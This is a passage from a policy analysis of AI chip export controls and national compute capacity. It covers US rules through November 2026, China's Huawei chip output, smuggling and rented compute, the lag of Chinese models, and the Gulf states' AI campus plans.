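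Under the early 2025 rules, BIS exempted certain foreign-made tools from the US controls if the exporter's own country listed the same item and applied the same licence review policy. An allied government could therefore license exports itself, provided that it followed the US review policy. The tool restrictions are aimed at China and other arms-embargoed states. A French or Indian chip factory can buy the machines, although it would need many years to make chips comparable to TSMC's.

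### The diffusion framework

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI exports worldwide. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to every destination, with looser terms for states the United States trusted more. It also controlled the export of the trained parameters of the most powerful closed models.

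The first tier consisted of the United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan and France, which could buy without limits. The third tier was states under arms embargoes, which could buy nothing. Almost every other country was in the second tier, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Poland, a NATO member, and 16 other members of the European Union were also in the second tier.

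According to ChinaTalk's guests, a buyer in a second-tier country could get chips in three ways. An order of up to about 1,700 H100s qualified for an exception with little paperwork. Larger orders needed a licence and counted toward a national cap of roughly 50,000 H100s, which all buyers in the country shared. A company that wanted more could apply to become a "verified end user", which required physical security, cybersecurity, regular chip counts and inspections by BIS.

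Fifty thousand H100s is about 3% of the compute that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. That is too little for a solo frontier program, so a second-tier state would have had to use the verified-user scheme, whose terms depended on a company's nationality. Microsoft, as a company from a first-tier state, could have built across the second tier under one authorization. G42, an Emirati AI company, would have needed a separate authorization for each country and faced different caps.

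This favoured American cloud companies over national programs, which some people saw as an advantage. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant for the think tank RAND, told ChinaTalk that the rule might make governments reconsider spending $5 billion to $10 billion in public money on data centres of doubtful value. Heim took a more favourable view of the framework, arguing that the total number of licences might fall because the big cloud companies had previously needed one for every shipment to places like the UAE. Both could be right, since the framework made it easier to have American data centres in a country and harder for the country to build its own.

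The framework never took effect in practice. Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would neither enforce nor keep the framework, amid protests from industry and allied governments. But BIS left the text in the regulations for another 18 months. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) describes the confusion this caused among exporters. During that time, second-tier states could buy freely only because BIS had promised not to apply the worldwide licence requirement.

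### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration also changed its mind several times about what China could buy. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia had designed the H20, a chip weak enough to sell to China without a licence. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 there, and the company wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments. In July the government said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

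In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip, though a generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into the regulations the next month. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for applications to sell China and Macau chips up to about the H200's level.

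Under the Federal Register text, shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers for use in the United States. Production for China may not take factory capacity from American buyers, and the Chinese customer has to screen its own users. The cap depends on American purchases of the same model, so it stops rising once American buyers move on to newer chips. China can therefore get many H200s in some years, but can't rely on them for a program that needs more chips every year.

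The reversals are also a warning to other states. In nine months, the United States went from blocking sales of a weak chip to its main rival to allowing sales of a much stronger one. A company can adapt to such changes by writing off stock, but a government planning a five-year program can't tell which policy will be in force when its later orders are due.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent American chips that they couldn't buy. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Only the results crossed the border. By 2025 the Chinese company ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, according to the analyst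 Dylan Patel on ChinaTalk, and Malaysia had added around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese firms.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media don't count. BIS will review licence applications case by case.

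"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s. This is less than half the size of the small orders that the diffusion framework would have allowed. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting work among sites, because BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that are networked to work as one. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centres contestable, so the rule's application to them may be disputed.

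BIS also restored the older licence requirements for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which the diffusion framework had replaced on paper, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The stated reason for adding these five countries is a higher-than-normal risk of chip diversion. The new requirement for them doesn't apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes these reports as monthly. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian company would need. Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after it was announced, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026).

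A state might try to avoid Nvidia by designing its own chip and having TSMC make it. Under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), factories must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or the designer has approved status. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer is in a place that needs a licence for AI chips, so it would be harder to get a Saudi or Singaporean design made than a Canadian one.

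The whole rule took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after BIS made it public, with two grace periods. Data centres that already served Chinese and other D:5 customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Certain shipments already on their way have 30 days to arrive under the old terms. The rule also formally repealed most of the diffusion framework, including its worldwide licence requirement and its control on model parameters.

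BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had directed and written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan they had never seen a BIS rule that BIS hadn't written. Export controls often move slowly because an agency has to draft them and other departments object. A future president in a hurry could presumably have a rule written outside the agency, as this one was.

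### Who can buy today

These rules sort the states that might attempt a solo program roughly as follows.

| Position in December 2026 | States | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Free to buy | Britain, Canada, France, Germany, most other EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India | The buyer can't have a parent company in Macau or a D:5 country |
| Licence needed | Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Vietnam | Since November 2023 |
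| Licence needed | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Since November 2026; qualifying buyers with US headquarters are exempt |
| Presumptively refused | Russia, Iran, North Korea | Other sanctions also apply |
| Presumptively refused, with an exception | China | Case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of the H200 |

Access varies within the middle group. BIS lists approved entities in the UAE that may use a licence exception closed to others there. A state with good relations with the US and large investments there may get its licences quickly. India's position has improved the most since January 2025, when it was a second-tier state subject to a cap. It can now buy as many chips as it can afford.

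The states in the top row don't have secure access, though. They can buy freely because BIS has chosen not to require a licence, and none of them has a vote on that choice.

### Could Washington cut off an ally?

If Britain or Canada left a joint project, announced its own frontier program and ordered 500,000 Nvidia chips, the US government would have several legal ways to stop the delivery quickly.

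Under the November rule, the secretary of commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. A designated ally would need a licence for each purchase, and BIS could refuse the licence, delay it or attach conditions, such as a ban on training models above a certain size. The exclusion for US-headquartered buyers would presumably apply too, so American cloud companies could keep building in the country. The designation would then mainly restrict chips owned by the state or its own companies, which are what a solo program needs most.

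The list is officially for countries with a high risk of diversion, and Britain would be hard to describe that way. But the 2018 act also allows controls for foreign policy reasons, which could cover almost any program that Washington considered a threat. BIS could issue a new interim final rule on that basis, and the one issued in November was enforced three days after publication. The act also exempts such decisions from most of the court review that applies to other federal rules.

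BIS can act even faster by sending a company a letter saying that certain sales now need a licence. Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a letter in August 2022, six weeks before the first public rule. The letter covered sales of the A100 and H100 to China and Russia and took effect immediately. Nvidia also learned of the April 2025 H20 decision by letter. Because Nvidia designs most of the AI chips sold on the open market, letters to it and one or two competitors would stop most deliveries within days. BIS could also put the organization running the program on the Entity List, a register of foreign buyers who need a licence for some or all American goods.

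The ally would keep the chips it had already installed. It could also rent more abroad, because the new limits on remote access apply only to customers from Macau and D:5 countries. Renting looks less promising in practice, since five American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Washington could pressure those companies or extend the data-centre rule to the ally's companies.

The obstacles to US controls are political and commercial, and Nvidia is the most obvious one. Patel argued on ChinaTalk that the diffusion framework would hurt Nvidia more than anyone, because the company wouldn't find other buyers for all the chips denied to some countries. Western data centres were short of space and power to run them. Heim said he had never seen such a public backlash against export controls, although he acknowledged that companies might have been exaggerating their losses because a new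 administration was about to take office. The US abandoned the framework within four months and reversed the H20 ban in about three.

But Nvidia would have less reason to fight controls on a single ally than it had to fight the diffusion framework, which covered most of the world. Chips were scarce enough in 2026 to push up rental prices, so Nvidia could probably sell a cancelled order to another buyer that had the electricity to run the chips. If American cloud companies could still build in the ally's territory, Nvidia might sell some of the same chips to them instead. Those companies would gain a captive customer, but they might not welcome the controls. Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support the diffusion framework, even though it would have hampered many of their competitors.

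Nvidia would worry more about the precedent. If the United States cut off Britain's chip supply, other governments would have to consider whether they could be next, and some would pay more for chips outside American control once good enough ones were available. An ally that makes something the American industry needs could also retaliate, which gives the Netherlands and South Korea some protection that Canada lacks.

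Congress is unlikely to do much to restrain controls in cases that involve China. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the November rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). An ally, unlike China, has supporters in Congress, but they would have to act after a measure was already in force.

The US seems unlikely to start with a sudden and complete ban on exports to a close ally. A licence requirement with slow approvals and tight conditions is much more plausible, because officials could describe it as a security review and relax it if the ally returned to negotiations. A harsher response would become more likely as the program's prospects improved, because Washington has little reason to stop an ally from training a mediocre model but much more reason to stop it from catching up.

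Even a modest risk that the United States would stop the chip supply could make a threat to leave a joint project empty. In the earlier worked example, a 50% risk turned a credible threat into an empty one, but a 25% risk would already make leaving worth no more than staying. The other members could therefore dismiss the threat even if they thought the United States would probably keep supplying chips.

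## China

China is the only state besides the United States that people usually think could build frontier AI alone. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts China's best models six to nine months behind America's, even though the United States has about seven times as much compute. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the compute ratio at nine to one.

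A leading developer's compute grows between 2.5-fold and fourfold a year, so Chinese developers, with a seventh as much, have the compute the leader had 17 to 25 months ago. Their models are only six to nine months behind, so they make up at least eight months in some other way. They might do it with better methods, which nobody can take away, or by using American chips and copying American models, which the United States can at least partly prevent. Whether China could keep a program going on its own depends mostly on which of these matters more.

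### Huawei's chips and the shortage of memory

Huawei, an electronics and telecoms company, designs most of China's own AI chips. SMIC, the country's leading chip factory operator, prints the circuits, and CXMT, its largest memory maker, has begun to produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Nvidia's output for the year is 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, or about 26 times as much computing power. At the high end of the estimate for Huawei, its output has 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

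Huawei's chip production is limited first by high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which until recently came from abroad. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the American export controls of December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to go into chips in 2026. CXMT can't yet make enough HBM to replace them. It was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, but a wafer takes around five months to become part of a finished chip.

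The 2026 product range shows how scarce memory is. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese HBM. Another 430,000 or so rely on the stockpile and on memory smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 on memory smuggled since. The remaining 750,000 are Ascend 950PRs, which probably use a slower, more plentiful kind of memory. Such chips are reasonably good at reading a user's prompt, which involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data. They are worse at writing the answer, because they have to fetch the AI model's parameters again for roughly every word.

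Memory should become less of a problem over the next two years. The analysts at SemiAnalysis expect CXMT to start 55,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers will want some of that memory, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share falls from 75% to 65%. By then the weakness of Huawei's processors will matter about as much as the memory shortage. Epoch AI separates the two effects by asking what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone:

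| Nvidia's advantage if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power produced | about 200 times | about 100 times |

The last row is the product of the two above it. Huawei's actual output in 2026 is much more than a two-hundredth of Nvidia's because most of its chips use foreign HBM or the slower memory.

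The processors are weak because SMIC can't buy EUV machines. It prints fine features with older equipment in several passes, which is slower, more expensive and more error-prone. Its best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC's next process should add only about 20%, and TSMC is improving too, so Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep its twofold advantage through 2030.

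Huawei nevertheless plans to quadruple the performance of its chips by 2028. Most of the gain has to come from putting more or larger pieces of silicon into each package, which increases the odds that a defect ruins an expensive part. If the plan works, the Ascend 970 will come close to matching in late 2028 a chip that Nvidia shipped in late 2024. The best Ascend of 2026 does 8-bit arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100. In the less precise 4-bit arithmetic that suits running models, Nvidia's lead per chip should grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

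Huawei has two ways around this. The first is to connect far more chips into one fast system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in a design due at the end of 2026, against 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But chips at opposite ends of such a system have to share crowded links, and Huawei hasn't published the figures that would show how much this slows them. The second, LogicFolding, stacks layers of circuits to get around SMIC's limits. Huawei has started with phone chips, which are small and run cool, and plans to use LogicFolding in AI chips from 2030. Nvidia will probably have its own stacked AI chips, with much denser layers, in 2028.

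Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia even if these forecasts were off by a fairly large amount. Such forecasts can go wrong, and Huawei moves quickly. Somala and Bye (2026) note in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it presented a faster version of its plans in September. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output, and the gap is still more than twentyfold at the extremes of Epoch AI's range. Smuggling ten times as much HBM as China makes for Huawei, at an implausible cost of over $40 billion, would raise that to 11%. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China makes 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, at most a fifth of what Nvidia should make in 2028.

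### Horinger, smuggled chips and rented data centres

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite photographs, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales. They estimate that about 113,000 chips were running there, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much compute.

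China's gap with the United States in AI computing power will not close soon. Workers began clearing land for Huawei's Horinger campus in October 2023, and the first AI building opened in June 2025. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which is less than Colossus 1 had in early 2025. An unconfirmed second phase could bring the campus to 50 buildings, but the added buildings would still need chips.

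China has therefore relied heavily on chips from elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute by the end of 2025, more than eight times what Horinger has now. It combines two estimates. The first, based on court cases and press reports about chips that left legitimate channels, is about 530,000 after allowing for false allegations and undetected cases. The second, based on reports of the number and size of dealers inside China, is about 700,000. The range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Detection rates of 10% and 80% are both compatible with the evidence. Published allegations alone account for almost 300,000, which is close to the low end of the range.

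Smuggled Nvidia chips made up about a third of China's compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 2 million H100-equivalents. The H20s that Nvidia sold to China legally added 220,000, and the two groups together made up over two-fifths of the total. Some of the nominally Chinese remainder also contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025 and the main one at Horinger, found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea.

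These numbers exclude the compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The 2026 figure exceeds Huawei's output for the year. But the 2027 forecast was published in October 2026, three weeks before the United States began to require licences for foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers on a large scale. Existing sites have until February 2027 to get one. If officials refuse most applications, China will lose more compute at that deadline than Huawei made in 2026. They might not refuse, because American chip and cloud companies earn money from these customers.

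Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute while the United States could not. The objection is fair, because American compute is split among at least five competing developers. Adding Huawei's 2026 output and the rented compute to the 2 million gives China roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, and somewhat more with other Chinese chips and new imports. OpenAI alone was on course for about 7 million by the end of 2026. Even if Beijing took every AI chip in the country from its internet companies, hospitals and universities, it would have only a little over half the compute of one American developer. The chips would also be of many types and spread over many sites, and xAI had trouble training on a mix of chips even in a single building.

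### What Chinese models can do

Most estimates of China's lag fall between four and nine months. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, gives the shortest estimate. Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that the lag could reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Scores on public tests look even better for China. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) quotes Bloomberg Intelligence analysts who found that the performance gap with the US fell to 6% in June 2026, from 9% in May and 10% to 15% over the previous year. One reason was that GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Zhipu (Z.ai), came first in a ranking of models that write software on their own. By October the gap was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing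 AI gap with US* (2026). The Chinese state owns the newspaper, but its figure continues the trend Bloomberg found.

A small gap in scores can hide a large gap in ability, though. Scores bunch together near the top when the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and developers can prepare for well-known tests. Government testers gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 a harder test in July 2026, when the model was released. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot later published under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

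*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the joint British and American evaluation described earlier, found K3 well behind the leading American models at hacking. It also compares K3 with other Chinese models. On the tasks with browser flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, released shortly before, scored 24%. In the simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest American models finished it in six and seven.

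The evaluation based K3's overall rating on the browser tasks alone. Its simulated network had no defenders, so finishing it doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-run company. Hacking is only one skill, but it is a useful one to test because it requires a long chain of correct decisions. K3 was much further behind on it than one would expect from a 6% gap.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one, as a possible reason for the gap. If Moonshot trained K3 partly on American models' answers, K3 would have seen few examples of advanced hacking, because the versions on sale have safeguards against it. K3 would then be weaker on tasks where safeguards limit the American models' answers than on other tasks. The test results fit this explanation but don't prove it, since a developer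 with less compute might also fall behind most on the hardest tasks.

Chinese models have improved quickly, even at hacking. CAISI, the American half of the testing team, called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model at its release in November 2025 but only a modest advance on DeepSeek's V3.1, particularly at hacking and mathematics. Eight months later, K3 could sometimes complete a full simulated attack. UK AISI also picked DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 as candidates for the most capable open-weight model at hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that tests of the two models showed the gap between open-weight and closed models had shrunk during 2026. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put that gap at six to seven months, with Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

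The lead within China has passed among at least three companies, so a single failed training run or the loss of one team wouldn't end a national program.

### Whose chips trained them

DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, it couldn't complete a training run, and it went back to Nvidia. Software was a large part of the trouble, because training keeps tens of thousands of chips exchanging data for weeks and Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes Chinese chip software as full of bugs, unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, although they could train on Chinese ones at extra cost.

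The position has improved since then. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models for users and are beginning to be used for training. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan's chips were about as good as the Ascend 910C, they had the computing power of 38,000 H100s, about 2% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Even if the claim is entirely true, it shows only that China can train a large model on its own hardware, not that it can train a leading one.

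Huawei's software could catch up with Nvidia's faster than its chips do. Nvidia improved its software tools by working with customers who pushed its hardware to the limit, and export controls now lead such customers to use Huawei instead. Chinese developers have a strong reason to get the most out of every chip. Many of them also publish their models anyway, so they may be more willing than American companies to show Huawei how those models work.

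### Electricity, researchers and money

Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that the country is building power plants on a vast scale, which could help it narrow the gap with the United States in AI. China needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. The Horinger data center in China gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of computing hardware, while Colossus 2 in the United States gets about 1,200, so Horinger uses two and a half times as much electricity for the same computing.

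China has enough power to run its AI chips. At Horinger's efficiency or a little worse, all the AI chips that Huawei makes in 2026 would draw two to three gigawatts before cooling. China's data centres already used about 140 terawatt-hours in 2024, an average of 16 gigawatts, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link*. More power wouldn't help much until China has more chips, but its power supply would become a real advantage if the chip shortage eased while American developers were still waiting for grid connections.

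China also trains enough researchers, as DeepSeek's mostly Chinese-educated team showed, but it struggles to keep the best ones. Wang writes that many go to American labs for the pay, the colleagues and the much larger supply of compute. Export controls therefore deprive China of some researchers as well as chips, and easing the chip shortage would probably bring some of them back.

Private money for AI is much scarcer in China than in the United States. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap in revenue is even wider. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic combined earn from AI. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic?*, by the Finnish asset manager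 Evli, cites annualized revenue of $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so the six Chinese firms presumably earn around $10 billion.

Chinese developers have plenty of users. On OpenRouter, a service where software developers choose among many models, the share of Chinese models rose from about 20% to 48% in the year to June 2026. But the models are cheap, and anyone can run the open-weight ones without paying the developer. Two Chinese developers that have published their accounts, MiniMax and Z.ai, don't expect a profit in the foreseeable future. Epoch AI's *In both China and the US, compute makes up more than 50%* found that the two companies spent two to three times what they earned. So did Anthropic at the time, but its investors were willing to cover far larger losses.

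The Chinese state could fund frontier AI itself. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 prioritizes domestic AI infrastructure, according to *China's AI Policies*, a survey of Chinese regulation up to May 2026. Beijing has also been willing to give up foreign chips to help its own industry. After the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip again in 2025, China restricted imports of it.

A government of China's size could raise enough money over several years to copy the fleet OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Horinger cost about $6.4 billion, or $79,000 for each H100-equivalent, and at that rate the copy would cost around $134 billion. But Huawei would need almost two years at its 2026 production rate to make the chips, and much longer if it used only Chinese HBM. By then OpenAI's fleet would be several times larger.

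### Will the gap close or widen?

Optimists about China think that efficient methods, plentiful power and state direction can make up for fewer chips. The past two years support their view, since Chinese models kept getting closer to American ones while American officials kept tightening export controls. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* calls it hubris to think that the United States could lock in its lead through chips, cloud computing and research. A chip shortage can also improve efficiency, because a company that can't buy more chips has to find better ways to use the ones it has.

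Others think China is following a frontier it couldn't have set. A follower can skip experiments that failed elsewhere, read what others publish and train on their models' answers (distillation). This saves compute only while someone else is ahead and those answers remain accessible. American companies are now trying to stop distillation while their government restricts rented compute, which Ahmed counts among the reasons the lag could grow. Parrack adds that compute will matter more as AI does more of the research.

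CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* takes the second view furthest, arguing that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 wouldn't bring it to half of Nvidia's. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's numbers, which imply that a hundredfold increase over 2026 would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as Nvidia should make in 2028. CFR's warning about exports is better supported. If the United States sold China three million H200s in one year, China would get more computing power than it could make itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

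If Washington instead cut off most foreign compute, the lag might grow by roughly 17 months by the end of 2028. Suppose China had 3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, after losing access to the rented chips, and added a million a year. It would have 5 million at the end of 2028, an increase of two-thirds. A leading American developer whose compute grew 2.5-fold a year would have more than six times its 2026 total. China's compute would therefore have shrunk by a factor of almost four relative to the developer's, and the lag estimate is the time the developer would take to grow by that factor.

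The lag in models would probably grow less than that, because so far it has been only about a third of what the gap in compute implies. Applying the same ratio adds about six months, for a total of 12 to 15 months. The ratio could worsen if distillation explains much of it, or improve if Chinese methods keep getting better. The two views lead to roughly these expectations:

| | If efficiency and state direction are enough | If China depends on the American frontier |
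|---|---|---|
| 2027 | A leading Chinese model trains mostly on Huawei chips; the lag stays between four and nine months despite the loss of some rented compute | Developers still need Nvidia chips for their best models; the lag passes nine months as rented compute and distillation become harder |
| 2028 | CXMT meets its memory targets and the lag is still under nine months, though Huawei makes only a few percent of Nvidia's output | The lag reaches a year or more, and is longest at hacking, research and other hard tasks |

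The second column looks more likely through 2028, mainly because China's reserve of foreign memory runs out at about the same time as the new rules on rented compute take effect. Chinese developers haven't yet had to work without both at once. But the optimists have been right so far about the direction of the gap, and a large American sale of H200s would make their 2027 forecast much easier to meet.

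### China's threat to leave

If China joined an international project and later threatened to leave, it would be threatening to return to roughly what it has now: several capable companies, ample power and a domestic chip industry. The other members could put little pressure on it by threatening to cut off the best chips, because the United States already does that. By contrast, an American ally's program might collapse if the chips stopped coming.

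China would still begin a solo program six to nine months behind the leaders. Strictly speaking, such a program has to keep pace with them, so China qualifies only if that delay is acceptable, which depends on what the models are for. The delay is acceptable for running factories, writing software or supplying cheap models to other countries. But models that far behind may be worth very little if the main benefits go to whoever first automates AI research or gains a decisive military advantage.

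In late 2026, China can credibly threaten to leave a joint project if the terms are poor. Delayed access to American models, in return for inspections and limits on its own companies, would give China little that it doesn't already have. The threat would not be credible if the project offered a secure supply of leading chips or prompt access to the best models, since China can't get either by itself. The American government would find such an offer hard to make, because it has spent four years trying to keep those chips from China.

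China could also leave with partners. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to work with countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America through a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). Partners in those regions would bring users and diplomatic support. But none of them makes high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so they would do little to ease the shortage that limits China most.

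The threat will probably weaken in 2027 and 2028 if the lag grows toward a year or more. China is also vulnerable to a wider cut-off. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, and Huawei's plan to stack circuits depends on foreign machines that are mostly still free of export controls. Besi, a Dutch company that makes some of these machines, got 45% of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. If governments restricted them too, Huawei's progress after 2030 would slow.

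China could become a much stronger competitor after 2030. A commenter in the 2025 forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* expected China to be well behind in 2027 but gave it a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030. By then, China might have its own EUV machines, and American developers could be running short of electricity. Epoch AI thinks Chinese EUV machines are unlikely before 2030 and says little about how soon after that they might arrive, so any date is largely a guess.

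China's leaders presumably know that their position may be weakest around 2028 and stronger a few years later. If so, they would have good reason to refuse any agreement around 2028 that permanently fixed their share, and to ask for a short one that they could renegotiate once Chinese factories had caught up.

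## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have more money and energy per head than almost any other state, but they make no AI chips. Gulf sovereign wealth funds, which invest the states' savings, manage over $5 trillion (Alexander, 2026, *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*). The largest, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, has about $1.2 trillion.

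A solo program without paying customers would empty Abu Dhabi's largest fund in the fourth or fifth year. This assumes the program matched OpenAI's planned $50 billion of compute spending for 2026, then multiplied its budget by 2 to 3.5 each year to keep up with the leaders. Before the 2026 Iran war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE to run budget surpluses of $158 billion over five years, or about $32 billion a year.

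Energy is less of a problem. A recent Saudi solar project sells electricity for 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and an Emirati company is building 5.2 gigawatts of solar panels and a very large battery, due in 2027, mainly to power data centres. Heat offsets some of this advantage, because Gulf data centres use about 15% more electricity than the world average for the same computing. Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE as the most competitive places for data centres, largely because big projects there move fastest, though with a one-year delay the United States would drop to fifth.

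### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents unveiled a 5-gigawatt AI campus, the largest such deployment outside the United States according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). At full size it could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project. The first part is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

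None of Stargate UAE seems to have been running by mid-November 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, updated on November 18, lists current capacity as zero and projects the first 200 megawatts for December. Its latest satellite image is a year old, so the estimate is based partly on the progress of a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, that is more than a year late. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported that a senior Abu Dhabi official had promised the first phase for that quarter. In late October, G42 still expected the first phase by the end of the year but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

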